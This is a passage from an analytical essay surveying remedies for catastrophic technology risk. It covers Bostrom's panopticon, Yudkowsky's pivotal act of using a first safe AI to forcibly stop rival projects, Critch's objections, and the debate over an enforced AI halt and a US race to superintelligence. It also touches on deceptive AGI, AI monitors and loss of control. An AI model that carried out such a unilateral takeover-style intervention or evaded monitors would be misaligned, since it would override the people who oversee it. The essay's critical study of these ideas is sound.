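| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states, with strong incentives to use a terrible weapon |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Vast numbers of people who each gain from a slightly harmful act |
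| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people who use a technology with a hidden risk |

Bostrom finds it plausible that if destroying a city were easy, more than one person in a million would do it, and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people, which is why easy nukes would be so deadly. A harder technology could be just as dangerous if a single use did enough damage, for example a virus that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions.

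A safe first strike could have been possible in the Cold War if missile submarines had been easy to track, since neither superpower could then have relied on being able to retaliate. In a note, Bostrom suggests that a race to superintelligence may be a real case of type 2a, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

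The strangelets come from an imagined physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their calculations could be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons, and certainly no more than eight. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky they made their error in this calculation and not in the one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

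### Why policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

Stopping all technological development would require stopping invention nearly everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the weapons they protect against. These measures gain time, but they are not a lasting solution if attack remains easier than defence.

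Bostrom suggests that changing motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. As a simplified example, suppose that the residual contains a million people, and that devastating civilization might take anywhere from one of them to all million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving their number lowers the chance that there are enough of them from 100% to log₁₀(500,000)/6, or about 95%. If the residual contained a thousand people and the range ran from one to a thousand, halving their number would lower the chance to about 90%.

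The remaining options are policing and global governance. Police would have to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment deters. But they would not stop a government from launching a first strike, and someone could release a deadly virus from a country that refused to watch its citizens. A global authority could compel that country to do so, ban first-strike weapons and send inspectors to check compliance. Bostrom concludes that policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to go on inventing. Type 0 vulnerabilities are an exception, because he defines them as cases in which even well-coordinated people would go ahead with the fatal technology.

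### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI interprets what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system.

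Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, which is under 1% of world output measured by purchasing power and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. The system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. The $140 figure is an assumption about future prices, and Bostrom does not estimate what the system would have cost when he wrote.

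Reliability is harder to achieve. If the system stopped 99.9% of 8,000 would-be destroyers, eight would get through. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, those eight could each destroy a city, which would be horrific, but civilization could survive it. The system would have to stop all 8,000 if a single release of a virus could kill billions.

### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it isn't. He argues that if it is vulnerable, a general ability to stabilise it would require greatly expanded policing and global governance. He thinks this gives some reason to develop these capacities, roughly in proportion to the probability that the world is vulnerable, but he declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. Among the reasons against, he lists the risks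 that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else timid and conventional, and that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live.

He does argue against waiting for the danger to appear. A panopticon would take many years to build, but a blogger might explain tomorrow how to turn a laboratory result into a weapon, perhaps leaving only hours or days to respond. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that such "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

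In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp call extreme policing and widespread surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution". That goes further than his paper does. But their worry about how others will use the paper is reasonable, because a minister who read only the summary of policy implications could easily mistake his conditional argument for a recommendation.

### When the remedy is the catastrophe

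A surveillance state that nobody can overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a global government without rival states, and with AI to entrench it, could keep its constitution for an extremely long time. Better surveillance could also expose coup plotters, which might protect a democracy but would protect a dictatorship from its opponents just as well.

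The low bar for devastation matters here. Suppose, with invented figures, that black balls carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, which surveillance would cut to 1%, and let *t* be the chance that the system becomes a permanent tyranny. Surveillance then improves humanity's prospects only if

0.99 × (1 − *t*) > 0.90,

which means that *t* must be below about 9%. If most black balls would cause disasters from which humanity recovers, the existential risk might be only 2% without surveillance and 0.2% with it, and *t* would have to be below 1.8%. The recoverable disasters would still kill enormous numbers of people, and preventing them counts for a great deal.

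Bostrom hopes that good design can keep *t* low, for example by requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates and by showing each official only the information they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests using AI monitors and wiping their memories. These measures should help against a corrupt officer or a stolen archive, but they seem weaker against a government that can replace all the independent parties at once or change what the monitors look for. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein's finding that even democracies with strong legal traditions frequently fail to protect individual rights in their surveillance programmes.

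Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse one from being built in a panic. Cremer and Kemp's example of the Patriot Act gives this some support. The United States adopted the law, which expanded government surveillance, only 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. Cremer and Kemp draw the opposite lesson, that fear of catastrophe makes governments seize powers they later keep, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". Both views may be right, since a system built in calm times would still exist when a panic came.

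It is also unclear whether the surveillance would ever end. A vulnerability closes only when people find an affordable protection or lose the ability to do the damage. If neither happens, Bostrom says, the world is permanently vulnerable and the monitoring has to be permanent too. Defenders of a race can say that it will end one day, but defenders of the surveillance would have to show that people could live under it indefinitely without lasting harm.

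### Dangerous governments and missing evidence

Cremer and Kemp object that catastrophic technologies are most likely to come from powerful states, military industries and large technology firms, which often control the surveillance too. Bostrom largely agrees about states. He thinks stronger domestic control could make conflict between them worse, as it did when modern governments became able to conscript and tax whole populations for war. His remedy is global governance, but he also describes how decades of nuclear fear and more than ten trillion dollars of spending on nuclear arms led to only limited disarmament. He takes this as a reason to start early. It is also evidence, along with the failure of Baruch's plan, that global governance may be unachievable. Surveillance without global governance would leave type 2a unsolved and give each government more power over its own people.

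Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. No existing programme makes everyone wear a camera around their neck, so this is weak evidence about how well a complete panopticon would work. It is more relevant to the partial systems that governments are likely to build on the way to one.

The hypothesis is difficult to test. A century without a black ball would not refute it, because the ball might come later, and a near miss could support either the view that the world is vulnerable or the view that existing safeguards work. Many people in technology say that small groups can do ever more damage with germs, bombs or hacking, but the economist Robin Hanson wrote in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He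 also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes makes for bad policy, just as hard cases make bad law. The lack of a trend would not prove that the world is safe, since easy nukes would have arrived without one. But Bostrom makes the strength of his argument depend on the probability of a black ball, and nobody can estimate that probability, which is a serious weakness in the case for a permanent panopticon.

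### Narrower controls

Less drastic measures might provide much of the protection, and Bostrom recommends several as a prudent start. A few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for everyone, so nobody else would need their own machine. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who work with dangerous organisms, and governments could license amateur biology. The freedom tags could go only to people on a list of special concern. He notes that bad actors can get around existing laboratory controls by finding a country with laxer rules, and that the controls concentrate on samples of microbes when the greater danger is increasingly in information. These controls also work only for dangers that people have foreseen, and would be useless against a weapon made from glass and batteries.

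Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, proposes a map of possible technologies and how they depend on each other. People could use it to identify black balls, Bostrom's term for technologies that would by default destroy civilization, and avoid developing them. Ćirković argues that a good mechanic can repair a car without documentation for every part, because he knows what each group of parts does and which are likely to fail. This comparison makes the project seem easier than it is, since mechanics learn from cars that already exist and have already broken down. A detailed map of ways to destroy civilization would also help the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use them. Still, even a rough map could help regulators decide where to look.

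Ćirković also proposes reducing totalitarianism, which he thinks creates would-be destroyers. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, an oppressive panopticon would create some of the people it is meant to catch. However, a novel is weak evidence for this, and by Bostrom's reasoning about halving the residual, doubling it would raise the risk only modestly.

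Cremer and Kemp reject the choice between mass surveillance and a complete halt to technology. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. They also see no reason why humanity couldn't develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes while leaving dangerous inventions alone. Bostrom supports selective restraint, so his view is closer to theirs than their criticism suggests. They disagree about unforeseen discoveries, and a treaty on a large military programme provides little evidence about those.

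### Who decides

Cremer and Kemp care as much about who chooses a remedy as about which remedy is chosen. Some people would welcome the panopticon and others would be appalled by it, and they argue that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars should not decide the matter by advising the powerful. They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on such proposals and a wider public to approve them, since the public will bear the risk. They cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems more accurately than uniform ones, and evidence that democracies prevent famines and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

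An assembly could not meet in the few hours that Bostrom fears might be available, and it could not safely discuss a recipe for mass destruction. But a surveillance system that takes many years to build leaves plenty of time for public debate about whether to begin. Bostrom expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A vote then would probably approve the panopticon, so the limits that Cremer and Kemp want would have to be in force before the first such attack.

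## Using the first safe AI to stop every other project

Bostrom's surveillance system would need every government to take part or give way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described a route to safety that a single group could complete alone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the first developers of an AGI that doesn't kill everyone must use it to prevent anyone else from building one that does. He calls this a pivotal act. MIRI defines the term more broadly, as any event that secures a win for humanity or makes one much more likely, but most of the debate is about forcing other AI projects to stop.

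### Why one safe system would not be enough

Yudkowsky argues that restraint by the powerful AI developers would only postpone the danger. GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Even if all the powerful developers held back, he thinks weaker ones would gain that ability later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth.

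A group that aligned its own system would have made only that system safe. If, for example, each of five later projects carried an independent 20% risk of killing everyone, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The careful group would die too, so it would have to do something about the other projects.

Stopping every other project would not require an AI that shares all human values. A system that performs one enormous task and little else should be easier to align, and people at MIRI looked for the task that would make such a system safest to build. Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

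That sounds monstrous, and it makes sense only because he thinks extinction is nearly certain otherwise. In a simplified case, an act has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of ending the danger for good. The act raises humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 50% for someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely without it, but lowers that chance from 90% to 50% for someone who thinks extinction is 10% likely. People who disagree this much about the default danger will therefore disagree about pivotal acts even if they agree about everything else.

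### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't advocate it and that aligning a system to do it would be needlessly difficult. He uses it as a "mild overestimate" of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop others from destroying the world within six months or three years. He also uses it to test alignment proposals, by asking how each would apply to a system capable of something that large. Often the proposed system couldn't do anything on that scale, or would no longer be easy to align if it could.

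He also used a stand-in because every pivotal act he knew of lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public will seriously consider. Using an example he didn't endorse let him discuss the scale of such an act without defending a plan. One reader doubted that this would reassure anyone, since a person who objects to an act of war is unlikely to feel better after learning that the speaker has a different one in mind.

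Yudkowsky says there is no weak pivotal act, meaning something an AI could do that is harmless in itself but still stops every dangerous project, though many people have hoped for one. People can't stop the other projects themselves, because the other developers are about as capable as they are and do not want to stop. The AI would therefore have to do something its makers could not have worked out themselves, and weakness would not be enough to make such a system safe. An AI that improved public debate by posting well-argued comments on Twitter would be harmless, but it would not prevent a careless rival from destroying the world six months later.

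Yudkowsky compares a system strong enough for a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its design actively keeps it from melting down. The system's makers could not rehearse a world-changing act through a thousand failed attempts, because other people would notice the first. The system would have to learn in safe conditions and then behave well in dangerous ones it had never encountered. He thinks people could solve the problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect them to solve it on the first try and against a deadline.

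His case against weak acts is strong as long as the other developers remain unwilling to stop. But he treats that unwillingness as fixed, and a harmless system might achieve a good deal by helping to change their minds. The AI researcher Andrew Critch based much of his opposition on this possibility.

### What the intention does to a laboratory

In the first of two posts on pivotal acts published in 2022, Critch reports having met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AGI laboratory should forcibly shut down all the others. He uses "force" to mean anything that violates, or threatens to violate, other people's property or the norms of public communication, even if nobody gets hurt. He asks what would happen to an institution that intended such a shutdown for years before it could carry it out.

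A laboratory with this plan would have to hire people who could at least tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. They would find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which would be reluctant to help them. Trust inside the laboratory would also fail as the staff grew and turned over, because fewer people would know each other well and a newcomer with ordinary doubts might look like someone about to betray the plan. If the team eventually controlled a powerful system, its members would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them or prepare a defence. Critch thinks this would make rash acts hard to prevent just when they could raise existential risk.

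Employees who left would tell other laboratories about the plan, and staff there would have reason to fear for their equipment and perhaps for their own safety. Each laboratory would also see that the first to succeed could impose its own theory of alignment on the rest, and would take more risks to be first. In his second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that a laboratory with such a plan needs staff willing to violate state borders as well as property laws. A government that learned of this would presumably treat the laboratory as a threat to national security, or try to take it over. The laboratory's own chief executive would also have reason to worry, since an employee with a private idea of the greater good might use the AI against the company.

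A short post called *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* sets up a simple game that makes the effect on rivals clearer, though its author admits to not having checked the results carefully. Two equally capable developers decide whether to race. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, and the status quo is worth 0. Suppose that a rival is already racing, that a project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that safe AI is worth 1 to a developer who builds it first and 0.5 if the rival does. A developer who stays out can expect

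0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.

If the winner will immediately take control of all other AI development, the world runs the 20% risk only once, however many developers take part. Joining then gives an even chance of coming first and is worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.4, so joining is better than staying out. If nobody will carry out a pivotal act, both projects run their own 20% risk, and the world survives both with probability 0.64. Joining is then worth 0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.12, and staying out is better. With these invented numbers, a developer does better by joining the race only if there is a credible plan to end the danger. The game leaves out Critch's main fear, that racing would increase the 20% risk.

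### The step that Critch rejects

Critch breaks the usual argument for a pivotal act into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully. The second is that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

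Critch accepts the first premise. He would also accept the second if it said that "the world allows" other projects to continue, rather than that the group does. With that change the conclusion no longer follows, because the world can stop allowing something without asking one company to enforce the ban. Critch thinks the fallacy is assuming that the company has to do everything itself. A developer will probably have surprising systems to show before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed such things possible, and those people can then help bring in regulation.

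He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he thinks AGI developers should not plan this, partly because an AGI entrusted with so large an intervention might be deceptive in ways its makers did not understand.

The repair to the argument is fair, but it replaces a technical gamble with a political one. Governments considered Baruch's plan for atomic energy after seeing two cities destroyed, and they still did not agree on it. If Yudkowsky is right that the leader has about two years, a laboratory demonstration would have to persuade them faster. Critch doesn't promise that it would, but he claims that the attempt is safer and more practical than preparing to use force.

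### A pivotal outcome without a pivotal act

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes the change that humanity needs from how it comes about. Critch's example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on everyone, that would be a pivotal act. Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of the system in their own jurisdictions.

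Critch quotes Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists and agrees with it. Yudkowsky concludes that someone has to align a very powerful system, but Critch concludes that nobody should try to get the whole change out of a single actor. He argues that a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also thinks it is easier, despite the extra coordination, because those involved would not keep alarming everyone else or have to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains.

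Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the devices, and how they would monitor every computer in the world. He also asked what would happen to countries that refused, and how sure anyone could be that the authority in charge would stay friendly to its citizens. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such things are frightening, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's alternative was less frightening until Critch described it as concretely. Other readers asked what the system would do about a suspect computer in China or Russia, and whether a superhuman hacker could disable the detectors.

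These are good questions, and several apply equally to Bostrom's surveillance. Critch asked readers to take the merits of the immune system for granted because his subject was how an outcome comes about. That was a reasonable way to explain the distinction, but it doesn't show that any pivotal process is both sufficient and less coercive than the act it would replace. His claim that the process is safer depends on such a process existing.

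### Other replies

One defender of pivotal acts said that a "safer" plan could mean one that is less likely to cause a disaster or one that is less likely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators restricted Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did more harm. A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts may likewise be less likely to cause a disaster itself but leave the world exposed to someone else's AI. The commenter also feared that extra steps would slow down the most careful projects, and that a stigma on the subject would leave humanity unprepared if a pivotal act proved necessary.

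Others denied that a pivotal act has to be unilateral. They used a wider definition that would include an international moratorium if it lasted long enough to matter, and limited AI systems could later help enforce it. An opponent answered that an act relying on superhuman means of enforcement would be unilateral in practice, whoever ordered it. He could not imagine officials within the American government agreeing on such an act, let alone America and Europe, so he thought it would surprise nearly everyone with influence over the future. Both sides seem right about the cases they have in mind, and the wider definition covers both. An argument that a treaty would be justified does not support a secret project, even if people call both pivotal acts.

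The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that nobody should start a company in order to commit a pivotal act, but thought that good people who ended up with an AI able to stop every other project should perhaps use it. Their being in that position would suggest that rivals were close behind and that existing regulation had failed. Whether to act at once would then depend on how the risks of acting compared with the risks of waiting. Suppose a team thinks its system has a 40% chance of being misaligned now and a 20% chance after another year of work. Acting now gives a 60% chance of survival. If rivals have a 15% chance of destroying the world during that year, waiting gives a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.8), so the team should wait. If rivals have a 30% chance, waiting gives 56%, so the team should act now.

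Alexander asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get this calculation systematically wrong. One reason is that, in Critch's account, the staff have been selected for willingness to act and are eager to make a difference at last. Another applies even to unbiased teams. If five teams could each act, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The usual remedy is for the teams to consult one another and follow a common judgment, but this is difficult for rivals preparing to shut each other down.

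Another defender compared a pivotal act to putting out a fire: firefighters do not hold a vote on their methods while the building burns, and the occupants can have their say afterwards. But an AI laboratory would lack a fire brigade's legal authority and long experience of such emergencies, and the danger would not be visible to everyone, as flames are.

Other critics thought the idea of a pivotal act encourages people to look for heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading, and rarely with one decisive intervention. One critic guessed that there was only a 2–5% chance that the solution would be an act planned as pivotal. Defenders replied that the argument for layers is a generalisation about complex systems and can't be used to predict exceptions. They also asked how layers of protection would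 stop someone from training a lethal AGI on a home computer, which will one day be possible if computing keeps getting cheaper. One reader answered that governments and large companies would have much stronger systems by then and could contain the weaker one by exposing its plans and denying it resources. If that is true, Yudkowsky's claim that each newcomer threatens everyone is false, and there is much less need for a pivotal act. The need remains if a weak attacker can defeat a strong defender, as with Bostrom's easily made virus. Neither side had evidence that could settle this.

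### Time pressure inside the winning project

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, Thomas Cederborg disputes that stopping every rival project would give the victors all the time they need to decide what a more powerful AI should do. He asks what would happen among the people in charge.

He makes the assumptions as favourable as he can. A group of people with artificially enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that permanently removes all outside danger. The AI runs them as computer simulations with unlimited time to think and keeps them calm and sane. By majority vote, they can launch a "Sovereign" AI, which will reorganise the world according to its goals, or strip some of their own members of the vote. They have enhanced themselves in stages, testing each new method on only a quarter of the group. The most recently enhanced members, who are also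 the most capable, now realise that the latest method has changed their values. If the others find out, these members will lose their vote, so they can influence the Sovereign only if it is launched soon. They may be very good at persuading the others that waiting is dangerous.

The group might build an AI that works as designed but has the wrong goals. Cederborg argues that making an AI pursue a chosen goal and finding the flaws in that goal are different skills, much as putting a man on the Moon is different from predicting how the project will affect society. His example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Although this version was prominent, nobody noticed for years that it would give extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. He thinks a working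 AI built to that design would be far worse than extinction.

The story is arguably a long string of improbable details, and Cederborg grants that each one makes it less likely. He offers it only as a counterexample to the belief that stopping the competition guarantees time. It works as a counterexample, but it doesn't show that the pressure is probable. His second scenario is more convincing because it needs only ordinary politics. A limited AI answers to a large population and will permit a Sovereign if two-thirds vote for it. A majority favours one design, but a minority with other values is growing. If 70% support the design today and support falls by one percentage point a year, its supporters will lose their two-thirds majority in the fourth year. This gives them a reason to launch before they have finished checking the design, even with no outside enemy.

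Cederborg's majority is secure against rivals but still hurries to launch a Sovereign, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a pivotal act will lead to Ord's long reflection. A rule that nobody may launch a Sovereign for a century would help if the majority could not repeal it, but it would then be a form of lock-in, adopted by whoever happened to win.

The post's original title said that a pivotal act AI might not buy much time. One commenter objected that an act which doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another pointed to an example in MIRI's definition in which simulated researchers gain time but might still fail to solve alignment. Cederborg changed the title. The disagreement over wording matters because if "pivotal" describes how things turn out, nobody can be sure beforehand that an act is pivotal, and the people deciding whether to commit it can't use that to justify it.

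### From a pivotal act to an enforced halt

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* describes the pivotal act as "thoroughly out of fashion" and says laboratories, governments and think tanks are more interested in regulation and non-proliferation. Yudkowsky's public demands have also changed. In his 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every GPU sold, to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war between nations. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, propose international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024. *Only Law Can Prevent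 Extinction* demands a law that stops the growth of AGI capabilities well short of superintelligence, and it wants the limit set cautiously because nobody knows how much further developers can safely go.

The demand for a halt follows from pessimism about alignment. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, lists among the book's premises that a superintelligence will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. If so, the first group to build a superintelligence will have no safe AI to use against other projects. Yudkowsky was nearly as pessimistic in 2022, when he wrote that nobody was on course to align a system strong enough for a pivotal act, so his view of the danger has changed less than his remedy. The article objects that the book also needs, but barely defends, the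 premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. If a system could be superhuman at answering questions honestly and had no other goal, the case against limited AI would be much weaker.

A halt avoids several of Critch's objections. States would carry it out openly, no laboratory would have to plan an attack on its competitors, and nobody would gain by building AGI first. It also doesn't depend on an untested AI working correctly the first time. But it still requires coercion and accepting a catastrophic risk to avoid a worse one. A state that bombs a nuclear-armed rival's data centre may start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky openly accepts this risk because he ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. As with the pivotal act, someone who thinks the default danger is 10% will judge that trade-off very differently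 from someone who thinks it is 99%.

The halt would also have to last, because Yudkowsky argues that restraint only delays the danger unless hardware and software both stop improving. He proposed a ceiling on the computing power used in training that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, a limit that began at 10,000 chips would have to fall to about ten within a decade. Inspectors can watch a few thousand data centres, but a limit of ten chips would bring small businesses and private homes under inspection, and the halt would begin to resemble Bostrom's surveillance. Governments could lower the limit more slowly if they banned research into better algorithms, but they would then have to police what scientists think about and publish for as long as nobody knows how to align a superintelligence.

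## An American race to superintelligence

Unlike Yudkowsky, who wants every government to stop short of superintelligence, Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build it first. Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI, gave his reasons in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he published online in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the essay made him known almost overnight. The legal and security website Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and presents winning the race as the best way to reduce it.

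### The case for winning

In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate countries without it. Billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. Even nuclear weapons might not protect the country that was behind, because better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for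 every missile that remained.

Aschenbrenner (2024) expected China to compete once its leaders saw what was at stake. He thought Chinese factories could already make adequate chips, though a leading Huawei chip gave only a third to a half of the performance per dollar of a comparable Nvidia one. China had also added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the entire United States has. American companies had better algorithms, but he thought Chinese spies could easily steal them or a finished model, and he wrote that the laboratories were handing over their key secrets "on a silver platter". He wanted the United States to lock down the laboratories, and he expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

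A Chinese victory might be permanent. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but robot soldiers and police would obey a single leader, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are. He wants a free society to win because it can experiment and correct its mistakes, which is close to Ord's reason for wanting a long reflection.

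The size of the lead also matters for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks people can learn to control systems much smarter than themselves, but haven't yet. The leading country might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems improve very quickly by doing AI research themselves. With a two-year lead, it could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would end up four months behind, so it would probably not stop. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to want a treaty will also see how much it could gain by breaking one. He concludes that the United States should win the race and use its lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. His precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries got help with peaceful atomic energy in return for not building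 bombs.

The arithmetic of the lead is sound, but a government acts on its estimate of the lead, which may be wrong. Estimates of the missile gap were badly wrong, and advisers could easily tell a president with a two-year lead in AI that it was two months. The nuclear precedent is also weaker than Aschenbrenner suggests. The United States failed to get its terms accepted while it had a nuclear monopoly. The nonproliferation treaty came in 1968, when five countries had the bomb, and the Soviet Union and China kept theirs. The treaty suggests that countries far behind will sometimes accept such a bargain, but it is weak evidence about whether a defeated great power would.

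*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds it unclear how the last part of the plan would work. Washington would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and then either frighten Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care about the safety rules after winning. The paper notes that the Trump administration has announced a goal of global AI dominance but has shown little concern about alignment. The three risks in the title are that the United States loses the race, that the race starts a war, and that AI escapes human control.

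### Kreps's argument for speed

In *Racing toward clarity* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a separate reason for haste. She argues that the period before AGI is dangerous because governments are uncertain about what is coming, and that reaching AGI sooner would shorten it. Her argument could hold even if no country gained a decisive advantage.

In a hypothetical example, uncertainty about AI adds a 2% risk of catastrophic war each year before AGI arrives, and people then have a 10% chance of losing control of it. If AGI arrives in ten years, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.98¹⁰ × 0.9, or about 74%. If it arrives in five years, the chance of avoiding war rises from 82% to 90%. Getting there five years sooner is therefore worthwhile unless it raises the risk of losing control above about 19%.

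This depends on the uncertainty ending when AGI arrives. Rendall and colleagues grant that AGI might reduce misjudgments and help monitor arms control, but they give reasons to expect more uncertainty. Two governments could reach opposite conclusions about how AI had changed the balance of power. One of them might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had compromised its computers. And once AGI existed, each would have to wonder how soon the other would have superintelligence. If the annual risk of war rises after AGI, reaching AGI sooner only makes the more dangerous period start earlier.

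### Three barriers to victory

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that, if so, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it, because it would have to avoid a war, keep control of the superintelligence it built, and then remain a democracy.

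Katzke and Futerman first discuss the risk of war. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would make their nuclear deterrent useless, they would have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the conflict stayed small. Katzke and Futerman see a problem with each way the United States might escape this danger. Chinese leaders might not attack if they didn't realise what was at stake, but then America would have nobody to race. America is unlikely to keep the project secret, because it would need enormous data centres and power supplies. China might hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and there would be no time to spare for safety. Better security wouldn't remove the danger either, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer steal American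 models.

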